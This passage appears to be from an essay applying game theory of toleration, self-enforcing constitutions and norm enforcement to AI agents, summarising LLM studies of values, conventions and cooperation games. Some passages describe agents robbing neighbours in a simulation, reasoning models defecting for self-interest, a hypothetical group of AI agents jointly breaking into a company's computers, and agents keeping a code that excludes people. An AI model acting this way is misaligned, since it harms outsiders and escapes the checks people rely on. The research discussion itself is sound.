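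His reasoning can also apply to toleration. Suppose that many towns each contain both groups, and that local leaders look at a sample of other towns before choosing between grim trigger and constant intolerance. When δ is 0.8, a group should start by tolerating if the other is more than 12.5 percent likely to do the same. A few successful experiments could therefore spread toleration through an intolerant country. A tolerant country would change back only if leaders saw intolerance in more than seven-eighths of the towns they sampled. When δ is 0.4, the required chance rises to 75 percent, so conflict is harder to upset than toleration, although toleration is still an equilibrium.

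Some disputes need a rule that favours each group in turn. Suppose two processions want to cross the same narrow bridge. The group that goes first gets 2 and the group that waits gets 1, but if both push forward or both wait, neither gets anything. Without a rule for who goes first, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is one where each pushes forward two-thirds of the time. They then fail to coordinate five times out of nine, and each averages only two-thirds. A calendar that lets one group go first on odd dates and the other on even dates would raise each group's average to 1.5. Nobody needs to enforce the calendar, because a group that expects the other to push forward does better to wait.

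The calendar produces what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Each party follows a signal about what to do, and no party gains by disobeying as long as the others obey. The economist Herbert Gintis argued in *The Bounds of Reason* (2009) that social norms work like such signals. He also thought that self-interest alone cannot explain why people read a signal in the same way, and that people follow norms partly because they think they should. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) describe similar theories of law, in which legal institutions help people coordinate by announcing one of several possible equilibria.

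Equal turns are easy to accept, but many rules permanently favour one side. In *Natural Justice* (2005), the economist Ken Binmore argues that people evolved a sense of fairness because it helps them choose among equilibria without fighting. They ask what terms they would accept if they did not know which side they would be on. Since no outside power enforces these terms, each side must do better by keeping them than by breaking them. People also have to weigh one side's gains against the other's, which they learn to do from their culture. Binmore argues that bargaining power gradually shapes these weights until what people call fair is close to what they would have got by bargaining.

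We can estimate the result with a bargaining formula that John Nash proposed in 1950. When two parties can transfer benefits unit for unit, each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. Peace in the toleration game is worth 6 in total. If each group would get 1 from conflict, the deal adds 4, so each ends up with 3. If one group would get 3 from conflict and the other 1, the deal adds 2, so they end up with 4 and 2, as they did with the tax.

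If Binmore is right, a shift in power will eventually change what people consider fair, though older customs may protect the declining side for a while. Like the powerless creatures in Hume's example, a group that can neither disrupt the peace nor contribute to it has nothing to bargain with.

### Keeping a ruler within limits

A rule of toleration also has to bind whoever governs. Citizens are usually stronger than their ruler if they act together, but they are scattered and may not trust each other. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens.

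Suppose a ruler can take 3 units from either of two groups, A and B. A group loses 1 unit if it resists, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join in. If the ruler robs A, A wants to resist as long as B will help. But B would lose 1 unit to protect A's property, so in a single round B stays out and A gives in.

B has a reason to help if the same situation will arise again. Suppose that an unchecked ruler would rob each group about every other year, and that each would lose an average of 1.5 a year. If B's refusal would permanently end mutual defence, helping is worth the immediate loss of 1 when 1.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.4, where δ is the value B places on a gain next year relative to the same gain this year. A ruler who expects both groups to resist then has no reason to rob either.

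But both groups have to regard the same acts as breaches. If A thinks quartering soldiers in private houses violates its rights and B considers it a normal duty, A will resist alone and lose. People with different values are likely to disagree in this way. The ruler can also favour one group by robbing only A, perhaps sharing the proceeds with B. B then has nothing to gain from mutual defence at any δ.

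Weingast applies the argument to England. In the early 1680s, many Tories accepted the Crown's attacks on their Whig opponents. When James II turned against the Tories as well, the two parties joined to drive him out in 1688. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed royal acts that both parties condemned, which made it easier for them to recognise and resist any future breach. On this view, a constitution is useful even if nobody above the ruler can enforce it, because it helps citizens predict when others will resist.

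Democratic constitutions often fail. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that those adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (Rodriguez and Weingast, 2025) argues that a constitution must limit what groups can lose when their opponents hold power, because powerful groups that feel threatened will otherwise defend themselves by unconstitutional means. The paper therefore favours rules that protect such groups from the majority, even though these rules make government less democratic.

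This gives no reason to protect people who cannot disrupt the constitution. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast argue that American democracy could sustain itself by about 1800, except for the conflict over slavery. It became self-sustaining again after the Civil War, but only for white men. Before the war, slaveholding states could threaten to leave the union and had won constitutional protections for slavery. The constitution did not protect the people enslaved there, who had no comparable way to threaten it.

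*Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes new technologies, extends similar reasoning to AI systems with different goals. A system that is one small player among many has an interest in upholding common rules, because the rules let it benefit from what the others do. The others can also hold it in check. Nobody has to agree on what the system should ultimately want. But the argument depends on the system staying small, so it is weakest in the case Hume worried about, where one party no longer has to fear anybody's resentment.

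### Law without a strong state

The groups in Weingast's model defend each other against a ruler. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) use similar reasoning to explain how people can have law without a state to punish offenders. They point to medieval Iceland, merchant guilds and Gold Rush California as cases where ordinary people seem to have done much of the enforcement.

In their model, a seller deals with two buyers who pay in advance. Suppose each buyer pays 10 for goods worth 15, delivery costs the seller 5, and everyone values a unit of profit next period at 0.8 units today. The seller saves 5 by not delivering to one buyer. If only that buyer stays away for a period, the seller loses a profit of 5, which is worth 4 today, so cheating still pays. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses a profit of 10, which is worth 8 today and exceeds the 5 saved by cheating.

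When a seller cheats one of two buyers, the other has to give up a useful purchase to help punish the seller. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the uncheated buyer joins the boycott to show that the common rule is still worth defending. If either buyer stays out, the other concludes that the rule no longer serves that buyer's interests and stops boycotting too. The seller is then free to cheat both.

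The buyers may also disagree about what counts as cheating. One may care about the delivery date and the other about the packaging, and neither can fully explain its standards in advance. They need a public way of classifying conduct as wrongful or not, which Hadfield and Weingast call a common logic. A court, a guild or the village elders might provide it. These judges must give a single clear answer in doubtful cases, but they don't need the power to punish.

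People can have good reason to defend a common rule that ignores much of what they care about. Suppose the seller has a one in five chance of being able to cheat each buyer in any period. With the figures above, a buyer gains by joining a boycott if the rule will prevent more than a sixth of the acts that this buyer regards as cheating. The threshold is higher for the buyer who starts the boycott, who has to stay away for two periods instead of one and risks the other not joining. That buyer gains if the rule will prevent more than three-eighths of such acts when the other is certain to join, or more than three-quarters when the chance is even.

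The buyers also want the rule to last, because they are giving up purchases now in return for protection later. They want neutral judges who will hear their side, since each expects to have unusual cases of its own. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that features of the rule of law, such as stable rules and open hearings, may help people keep punishing offenders together. Their model simplifies the problem by assuming that both buyers see every delivery and always interpret the rule the same way. It also doesn't explain how they choose one rule over another.

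The rule will protect only people whose help is needed to enforce it. Hadfield and Weingast imagine a peasant joining two elite buyers. If the two can deter the seller from cheating by themselves, they can keep a rule that counts cheating as wrong only when the victim belongs to the elite. If trade changes so that a boycott works only when the peasant takes part, the rule has to cover the peasant as well. People can therefore gain or lose legal protection as their power changes.

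### Peace from interest or from principle

A modus vivendi is a peace that each side keeps because it would lose too much by breaking it, not because it thinks the terms are just. The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) that such an agreement depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". If one side becomes strong enough to win, it loses its reason to keep the peace.

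Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus instead. Citizens would share a conception of political justice, but each would support it for moral reasons drawn from their own religion or philosophy. One person may support religious freedom because they believe forced faith is worthless to God, and another because they believe people should run their own lives. Neither would give up the principle if they became part of the majority. In the toleration game, suppose that a group's conscience lowers the value it gets from imposing its code on a tolerant neighbour by at least 1 unit. Imposing then gives the group at most the 3 units it gets from toleration, so it has nothing to gain by imposing, however strong it becomes.

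Rawls's example of a modus vivendi was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. France is a good test of his argument. In 1598, after 36 years of religious wars, the Edict of Nantes was issued by Henry IV, a Protestant who had converted to Catholicism to secure his throne. Protestants made up less than a tenth of the population. The edict let them worship in specified places, hold public office and take disputes to special courts with some Protestant judges. In separate grants, Henry let them keep about 150 towns and strongholds, many with garrisons the Crown helped pay for.

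Fighting resumed in the 1620s. The Crown captured the Protestant port of La Rochelle in 1628, and the Peace of Alès in 1629 left Protestants their freedom of worship but took away their military strongholds. Protestants could no longer deter persecution by force. This created a commitment problem, because the Crown could promise to tolerate them and later break that promise with little to stop it.

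The Crown broke its promise, but not at once. It had Protestant allies abroad, and French Protestants stayed loyal during the civil wars of 1648 to 1653. The government confirmed their rights in 1652. From the 1660s, Louis XIV closed many of their churches and excluded them from one profession after another. In the 1680s his officials quartered soldiers on Protestant families to make them convert. He revoked the edict in 1685, and about 200,000 Protestants fled, although he had forbidden them to leave.

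Toleration in France thus outlived the Protestants' military power by 56 years. Habit, foreign alliances and the Protestants' usefulness probably helped sustain it. But too few powerful Catholics supported it on principle to stop the king once he decided to end it. Rawls thought a modus vivendi could grow into an overlapping consensus if institutions worked well for long enough, because people would come to trust each other and get used to compromise. This did not happen in France in nearly ninety years under the edict, though the edict's terms had never been equal and people had little say in government.

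In *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, Basu (2021) argues that Rawls underestimated self-interest as a basis for cooperation. If citizens benefit from democracy in the long run, they have a selfish reason to compromise and to defend their opponents' rights, since they may need the same help later. Rawls compared a modus vivendi, an arrangement kept out of self-interest, to a treaty between hostile states. Basu replies that democratic citizens have agreed in advance to take turns in power. They knew they would lose some elections, so losing one is no reason to abandon the arrangement.

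The reply works well for ordinary changes of government. It is less convincing if one group becomes a permanent majority or takes control of the army, because that group no longer expects to need its opponents' help. Basu accepts that unforeseen changes can destroy the incentives to cooperate, but notes that citizens can sometimes save the arrangement if enough of them still expect each other to defend it.

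Even principled people need such expectations. *When Public Reason Fails Us* describes people who want to treat others justly, but only if they are reasonably sure that others will do the same. A society made up entirely of such people could still be unjust because, like the stag hunters, each might doubt that the others will do their part.

### The same rule for different reasons

An overlapping consensus still requires people to share a conception of political justice. Gerald Gaus argued in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) that they don't need one. In his view, a moral rule is justified to everyone it governs if each person has sufficient reasons of their own to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. These reasons can differ completely from person to person.

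Suppose that evangelists want to preach anywhere in a town and secular residents want to ban street preaching. Each side would rather have no rule than accept the other's. But both would rather limit preaching to certain squares, or to certain days, than have no rule. Both compromises pass Gaus's test, while the ban and the right to preach anywhere do not. The evangelists may prefer the squares and the residents the days, but Gaus does not think that moral argument has to settle the choice. Custom can settle it, as with Lewis's conventions. Once the town has adopted one compromise, both sides have reason to follow it and can fairly blame anybody who doesn't.

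Gaus's test compares a rule with having no rule, judged by each person's own values. It does not consider what that person could win in a fight, so a shift in power does not change which rules pass. The stronger side may still stop following them. Gaus relied partly on evidence that many people will bear a loss to follow rules they accept and to punish those who break them. The public goods experiments only partly support this, since some players also punished contributors.

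Weak groups do better in Gaus's theory than in bargaining theories, because their objections count as much as anybody else's. But their acceptance can be easy to get. Labourers who own nothing might prefer almost any system of property to none if the alternative was chaos and hunger. Their acceptance would then justify a rule that left them very poor. They would also still need somebody to enforce the rule on their behalf.

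### Rules for people who share no morality

Michael Moehler, in *Minimal Morality* (2018), considers people who cannot find even this much common moral ground. He proposes a morality with more than one level. People who share moral ideals live by them. When they deal with people who do not share those ideals, they fall back on a minimal morality that requires only prudence and a strong interest in lasting peace. Its terms follow Nash's bargaining formula, except that everyone must first have enough to live on, if resources allow. Moehler includes this minimum because he thinks people who cannot live on their share have little to lose by breaking the peace.

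For example, suppose peace gives two groups 100 to divide, while fighting would leave the stronger with 70 and the weaker with nothing. Peace adds 30, which Nash's formula splits equally, so the stronger group gets 85 and the weaker gets 15. If the weaker group needs 25 to live, Moehler's version gives them 75 and 25, which is still better for the stronger group than fighting.

If the stronger group gains power and could get 80 by fighting, the simple bargain would be 90 and 10. Moehler's terms would still be 75 and 25, so the stronger group would now gain by going to war. It might still keep the peace because it expects to be weak one day, or because it values peace for reasons beyond the 100 being divided. Moehler assumes a strong interest in lasting peace, which makes this more likely. Without that assumption, the minimum is secure only while the weaker group can do enough harm in a war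 to deter the stronger one.

Some people could not disrupt the peace even if they were starving. Prudence alone gives others no reason to guarantee these people the minimum, so they depend on the moral ideals at the other level of Moehler's theory. They are safe only if powerful people hold a moral code that protects them and follow it even when they have to give something up.

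## Do AI agents share a moral code with each other and with people?

A moral code's ability to protect weaker AI agents depends on whether LLMs express similar values, whether agents act on the values they express, and whether they hold each other to those values. One of these can be true without the others. For example, an agent can praise honesty and then lie, or keep its own promises but do nothing when another agent breaks one.

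### Stated values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted human values into ten kinds, including power, security, tradition, benevolence (care for people one knows) and universalism (concern for everybody and for nature). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used his theory in *Do LLMs Have Values?* to compare 106 LLMs with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. They asked each model 150,000 questions across 625 scenarios, then converted the models' and people's answers into scores on the ten values.

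The models clustered tightly, mostly outside the range of human answers. The two most different groups in the country comparison were 0.484 apart on the researchers' measure, and most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled. Larger commercial models clustered more tightly than smaller open ones.

The models still differed from one another. The researchers sorted the survey's respondents into five types and matched each model to one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched a type that scores high on novelty, power and independence. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company, matched a more conventional type whose members care about power but hardly at all about novelty.

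Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report that 11 of 21 representative models gave less varied answers than any national population. This is less surprising given that they compared each model's repeated answers with the answers of thousands of different people. One person answering many times would probably also vary less than a country.

Survey answers may also differ from what a model expresses in ordinary use. *Values in the Wild* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude. According to the summary in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the values Claude expressed fell into five groups: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. Some values, such as transparency, came up in many kinds of conversation, while others, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice, depended on the subject.

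### Common training, different instructions

Models resemble each other partly because developers train them on much of the same public text. A model that learns to predict this text also learns what people usually praise and condemn. Developers then train it further to give answers that human raters prefer or that follow written principles, and most companies want their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the narrow cluster to this later training, which developers use to make models stable and controllable.

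The developers' published rules also overlap. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, rewritten in 2026, both call for honesty and forbid helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction. Within such limits, both generally give priority to the developer's own rules, then to the instructions of the business deploying the model, and then to those of the person using it.

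A shared rule to serve whoever is in charge can give two agents opposite aims. Suppose a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to negotiate a price. Both copies follow the rule, so the buyer's copy pushes the price down and the seller's pushes it up. They can still reach a deal if both keep to the limits on lying, much as the merchants of Livorno and Goa could trade because they agreed on what counted as a breach.

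Instructions can also change which values an agent expresses. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten LLMs dilemmas in which two of Schwartz's values conflict. In one, a government wants to monitor everybody's data to prevent terrorism, which sets security against independence. They asked each model for a neutral answer and also had it support one side or the other, for example as a security official or a civil-rights activist. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the model had to support it, lower in the neutral answer, and lowest when the model had to oppose it.

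A model playing a role may keep its own values, just as a lawyer arguing for a client keeps their own convictions. But other parties deal with the agent in its role and usually can't see its instructions, so even if they know which model it runs on, they have only part of the information they need.

This flexibility had some limits. When the researchers asked models to judge a value negatively, some values were harder to shift than others. Under high stakes and time pressure, models gave less weight to pleasure and more to security and achieving goals.

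### From values to conduct

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also compared the models' responses to the dilemmas with their answers to a standard questionnaire, which describes 40 people and asks how closely the respondent resembles each one. Universalism mattered less in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire for eight of the ten models, relative to their other values. Benevolence and tradition mattered more for all ten. So a model that endorses equal treatment in the abstract may favour people close at hand when it has to choose.

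Another LLM, GPT-4o, scored the answers, though it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. A more serious limit is that answering a written dilemma has no consequences for the model. Simulated worlds are somewhat closer to a test of conduct, because agents in them can gain or lose by what they do.

*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-based simulation of hunter-gatherers. Agents could gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob and fight, and they died if their health ran out. The researchers prompted each agent to follow one of four moral codes: help anybody, help those who help in return, help only family, or help nobody. All the agents in a run used the same model, usually GPT-5-mini.

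A second model then tried to identify each agent's code from its behaviour alone, and was right 89 percent of the time. Checking each plan against their assigned code before acting helped the agents stay consistent. In a simpler design without this check, long-term memory or a planning step, the figure fell to 67 percent. Even so, training did not stop the model behind the agents from robbing its neighbours when its instructions favoured doing so.

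### Conventions that need no enforcement

Groups of LLM agents can develop common rules that nobody gave them. Most experiments on this use the naming game, in which two agents meet and each picks a name for something without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose fewer points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent meetings. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) stresses that the agents have a reason to match their current partner but no explicit incentive to reach agreement across the whole group.

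Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game with LLMs in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), mainly in groups of 24. The groups settled on a common name without a leader. Sometimes a group favoured one name even though its members had shown no preference for it at the start, because small differences in how agents reacted to early matches and mismatches added up. A large enough minority that always used another name could change the convention. Ashery and colleagues cite a similar experiment with people in which the minority had to be about 25 percent of the group.

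*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve language models in groups of 24 agents. Those that reached a convention did so 2 to 28 times as fast as a standard mathematical model of the game, which takes a median of 2,076 meetings. In one run, six committed agents took only 162 meetings to overturn a convention that all 24 had held. The tipping point, meaning the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, could be estimated for seven models. None fell between 21 and 25 percent, the range for people, so human experiments are a poor guide to how stable conventions among AI agents will be.

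These are conventions in Lewis's sense. An agent that departs from one loses points at once, so it has no incentive to depart and the others don't need to punish it. The committed agents stuck to their name even when it lost them points, but only because the researchers had fixed their choice.

### Agreeing on what is fair

Choosing a fair division is harder, because people may want different rules. In an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups of five students chose a principle for distributing income before they knew how much they would receive. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum or a cap on inequality. If a group did not agree unanimously, a random draw would settle its payoffs.

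*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with LLM agents, which took turns discussing the principles and then voted. The study also varied the models and the language. The table shows how many groups agreed on each principle.

| Groups | Total | Average with a minimum | Highest minimum | Other principles | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
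| Students | 34 | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| AI, main experiment | 33 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| AI, US models | 33 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| AI, Chinese models | 33 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| AI, English | 34 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AI, Mandarin | 34 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| AI, Spanish | 34 | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

The same principle was the most common choice among both people and AI agents, and in the main experiment the AI groups agreed more often than the students did. Individual agents also moved further towards their group's choice. But nearly half of the groups that used Spanish failed to agree, and Chinese models were much more likely than American ones to prioritize the lowest income. Agents from different developers might therefore have more trouble agreeing than copies of one model.

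The models' training data may also have included the original experiment or the philosophy behind it, which would make the usual answer easy to reproduce. The payoffs were symbolic, and the program applied whatever rule the group had chosen, so no agent could break the agreement or had to decide whether to punish another for breaking it.

### Does any agent pay to enforce a rule?

Agents in Zhou and colleagues' simulation could act against each other at a loss to themselves. An attacker lost health and gained no food, and an agent that refused to hunt with another gave up a possible partner. Each run began with eight agents, two for each moral code, and children inherited their parents' code. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had members at the end. More than one type could survive the same run.

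| Setting | Runs | Help anybody | Help those who help in return | Help only family | Help nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Codes hidden from others | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in only four of the 20 runs. When food was scarce, reciprocating agents kept them out of joint hunts, family-minded agents attacked them first, and the selfish agents attacked each other. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation was the main reason for survival. But there were few runs, and when food was plentiful the selfish type survived as often as the reciprocating type.

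Some agents took actions that hurt both themselves and uncooperative agents, but this is weak evidence that they were enforcing a norm. The selfish agents attacked rivals for food, and the reciprocating agents were instructed to help only those who helped in return. No agent clearly accepted a loss to uphold a rule that wasn't in its prompt.

An earlier study, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), trained 16 simpler agents by trial and error. In each round, an agent chose a partner after seeing every agent's last move, and the two played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Some agents learned from these payoffs alone. Others learned instead from a moral reward, such as one for maximising the pair's total payoff, for making payoffs equal or, at the other extreme, for harming others.

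One type of agent followed a rule of conditional cooperation, under which it lost 5 points if it defected against an agent that had cooperated in the previous round and otherwise received a reward of zero. These agents learned to cooperate almost always, but they also learned to choose known defectors as partners, because nothing they did to a defector could break their rule. In each of these rounds, the defector got a payoff of 4 and the conditional cooperator got nothing.

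About 60 percent of choices were cooperative in populations where half the agents followed this rule, compared with about 70 percent where half the agents maximised the pair's combined payoff or earned a reward for every act of cooperation. Tennant and colleagues note that no agent penalised the exploiters. The rule governed an agent's own conduct and gave it no reason to respond when another agent defected.

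### Would any group of agents arrive at a code?

DeLesley Hutchins argues that agents with something to gain from cooperating will have to work out a moral code, whatever they ultimately want. Hutchins (2024), in *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, starts from five premises:

1. There is a group of intelligent agents who interact and can negotiate.
2. They have different goals, and each generally acts selfishly to achieve its own.
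3. They can cooperate or defect, with payoffs broadly like those of the prisoner's dilemma.
4. Consistent cooperation brings larger benefits over time, and these benefits, such as safety, money or computing power, are useful for almost any goal.
5. Each agent can adopt a moral code, which limits what it may do in pursuit of its goals, and can tell others what the code is.

Agents can see each other's actions but often not each other's goals. Each agent first judges an action by how it affects its own interests. It then considers kinds of action, such as killing or theft, and asks what would happen if everybody were allowed to do them. If that would stop others from pursuing their goals, the agent has a reason to propose a ban. Agents with many different goals are more likely to accept such a ban because it benefits them.

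In Hutchins's example, one agent wants to make paperclips by any means, another wants profit, and a third wants to protect biodiversity. Their shared code would forbid the paperclip maker to kill or subjugate the others but would still let it make paperclips, perhaps with steel it buys from the profit seeker. As in Gaus's theory, the agents don't have to agree on why a rule is good. They negotiate the details and need only a minimal set of rules in common.

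Finally, Hutchins concludes that the code must oblige members to detect breaches and to punish or exclude offenders. Without enforcement, the code would not last, because free riders could enjoy its benefits while breaking it.

The argument plausibly describes what a lasting code would contain, but it doesn't show that agents must reach one. The third and fourth premises describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The folk theorem implies that such a game can also settle into constant defection or a very lopsided bargain. Negotiation may help agents avoid these outcomes, but agents could also use it to bargain for an unfair code.

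The duty to enforce raises the same difficulty. Punishing is itself a social dilemma, so writing the duty into the code doesn't ensure that anyone carries it out. Agents would also need a reason to punish. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, for example, each buyer joins the boycott to keep the other's support.

Hutchins proposes testing moral codes in simulations where groups with different codes compete and researchers keep the codes that do best. The researchers would assign the first codes because he doubted in 2024 that LLMs could negotiate their own. The experiment could therefore show which codes last, but not whether selfish agents would agree to them.

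### Where the group ends

Hutchins concedes that the argument fails if one agent becomes powerful enough to dominate all the others, because no group would remain for it to negotiate with. He thinks this is unlikely because several companies have models of similar ability. Even the many copies of one model, working under different instructions, would have to coordinate with each other before they could dominate other agents.

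Hutchins considers separate groups a greater danger. Agents who deal mostly with each other have little reason to cooperate with outsiders, so AI agents might keep one code among themselves and leave people out of it. Asking what would happen if everybody did the same can't prevent this, because the answer depends on who counts as "everybody". He wants the group to be as large as practical but admits he can't derive this from first principles.

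If a group of AI agents shared information and divided up the work to break into an outside company's computers, they would be cooperating with each other while violating their obligations to others. A raider who robs a neighbouring people and brings the loot home does the same.

### Learning the local rules

AI agents that work among people could learn the rules already in force there instead of inventing a code. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call this ability normative competence. They criticise developers for relying on written principles, such as the *Model Spec*, without a clear account of what a norm is. For example, an AI moderator with a written rule against slurs might ban members of a minority for using a slur that their community has reclaimed.

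Under one proposal, an agent infers norms by watching what people do and working out how much of it their individual goals can explain. Suppose that people in a hurry all walk round a lawn when crossing it would be quicker. Their goals don't explain the detour, so the agent infers a rule against walking on the grass and follows it too. Edelman and colleagues argue that agents could learn norms this way from only a few examples.

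Another proposal is for the agent to imagine a negotiation when existing rules don't fit. The agent asks which rule the people affected would agree to, or what would happen if everybody acted the same way, and uses the answer. The moderator could then see that a ban on reclaimed words is hard to justify to the people it is meant to protect.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that both proposals are still largely theoretical. Learning from behaviour also has a weakness, because people may follow a norm that most of them privately reject. An agent that watched the young husbands in the Saudi study would have learned that wives should not work outside the home. By following that rule, the agent would have given the men another reason to think others supported it.

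Agents could avoid this mistake by asking people as well as watching them. Edelman and colleagues describe a project by Oliver Klingefjord and others in which an LLM interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should answer hard questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. People who began with slogans often moved on to what they would consider when advising her, such as whether she could talk to someone with more life experience. Participants then judged which considerations were wiser in which situations, and the researchers combined these judgements into a common guide. Eighty-nine percent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own view had not won.

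## Are AI agents inclined to cooperate?

An agent that knows the local rules may still gain more by breaking them. A cooperative bias would make it less likely to do so. Since 2023, researchers have looked for such a bias in LLMs, mostly with games that economists designed for people. The results vary by model generation, developer and prompt.

### Early models

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 kinds of two-player game for ten rounds each. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, including the prisoner's dilemma. When a programmed partner defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one, GPT-4 never cooperated again. But when the researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in the third round.

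The models did worse when they had to coordinate. In one game, as in the dispute over the bridge, each player preferred a different outcome but both lost if they failed to agree. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between the two options, though it improved when it had to predict the partner's choice before making its own. Tewolde and colleagues report that two later models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, often failed to reach the better equilibrium of a stag hunt, in which both players hunt the stag. A hunter who settles for a hare gives up a larger share of the stag, so selfishness does not explain this failure.

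*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found more forgiveness in two of the three models it tested. GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do, and tended to forgive opponents that defected less than 30 percent of the time. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated.

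These opponents ignored what the model did, so cooperating with them could never raise its score. With the payoffs from the first section, each cooperative move would have lowered the model's score by 1 point. The models were instructed to get as many points as possible in the long run, but a model that hadn't recognized that its opponent was random could still have cooperated to try to get cooperation in return.

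Some of Llama 2's apparent kindness came from failing to use the information in its prompt. Against an opponent that always defected, it stopped cooperating within about ten rounds. But when the prompt listed every past round, it gradually resumed cooperating, and it was cooperating fully after round 50. It kept defecting when the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, so Fontana and colleagues used that shorter record in their main experiments.

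### Models that reason at length

In late 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem in writing, step by step, before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four of these with models from the same developers that answer directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who received 200. These are the payoffs from the first section multiplied by 100. In the public goods game, four players could each keep 100 points or put them in a pot that doubled. The prompts did not tell the models to maximise anything. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 one-round games.

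| Models (direct / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, direct | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, direct | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning made a large difference to the OpenAI and Google models. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected without it, and Claude mostly cooperated with it.

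Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out its reasoning before it chose. Its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96 percent to 33 percent when it reasoned in fifteen steps. In one trial, the last step GPT-4o listed was to ensure its self-interest, although the prompt had not set that goal.

The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google were also less willing to punish. In one game, a player gained 30 points by making another lose 50, and the model could give up 6 points to take 30 from the first player. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. So some LLMs will accept a loss to punish a wrong done to someone else, at least in a single hypothetical round.

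When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four, cooperation fell as the share of o1 players rose. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started by cooperating 95 percent of the time, but the group's cooperation rate ended below half. The o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in the same group, but all-o1 groups earned less than a fifth as much as all-GPT-4o groups.

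*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern over fifteen rounds. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round and could contribute to a pot that grew by 60 percent. Each round, they also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. The prompts again stated no goal. Models that answered directly contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. Llama-3.3-70B gave the most, slightly more than the 18.3 tokens that people gave in the experiment the game was based on. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its choices, often explaining that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

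The generous models relied less on punishment than people do. People in the original experiment handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the models that answered directly handed out at most one punishment for every two rewards, and GPT-4o almost none. These models had little need to punish each other, since none of them gave 5 tokens or fewer. These results therefore don't show whether they would punish a persistent free rider.

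Some reasoning models fell short in ways other than selfishness. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini kept giving about half its tokens whatever the others did. Two of the reasoning models had only one run each, so their averages are unreliable.

### Differences between developers

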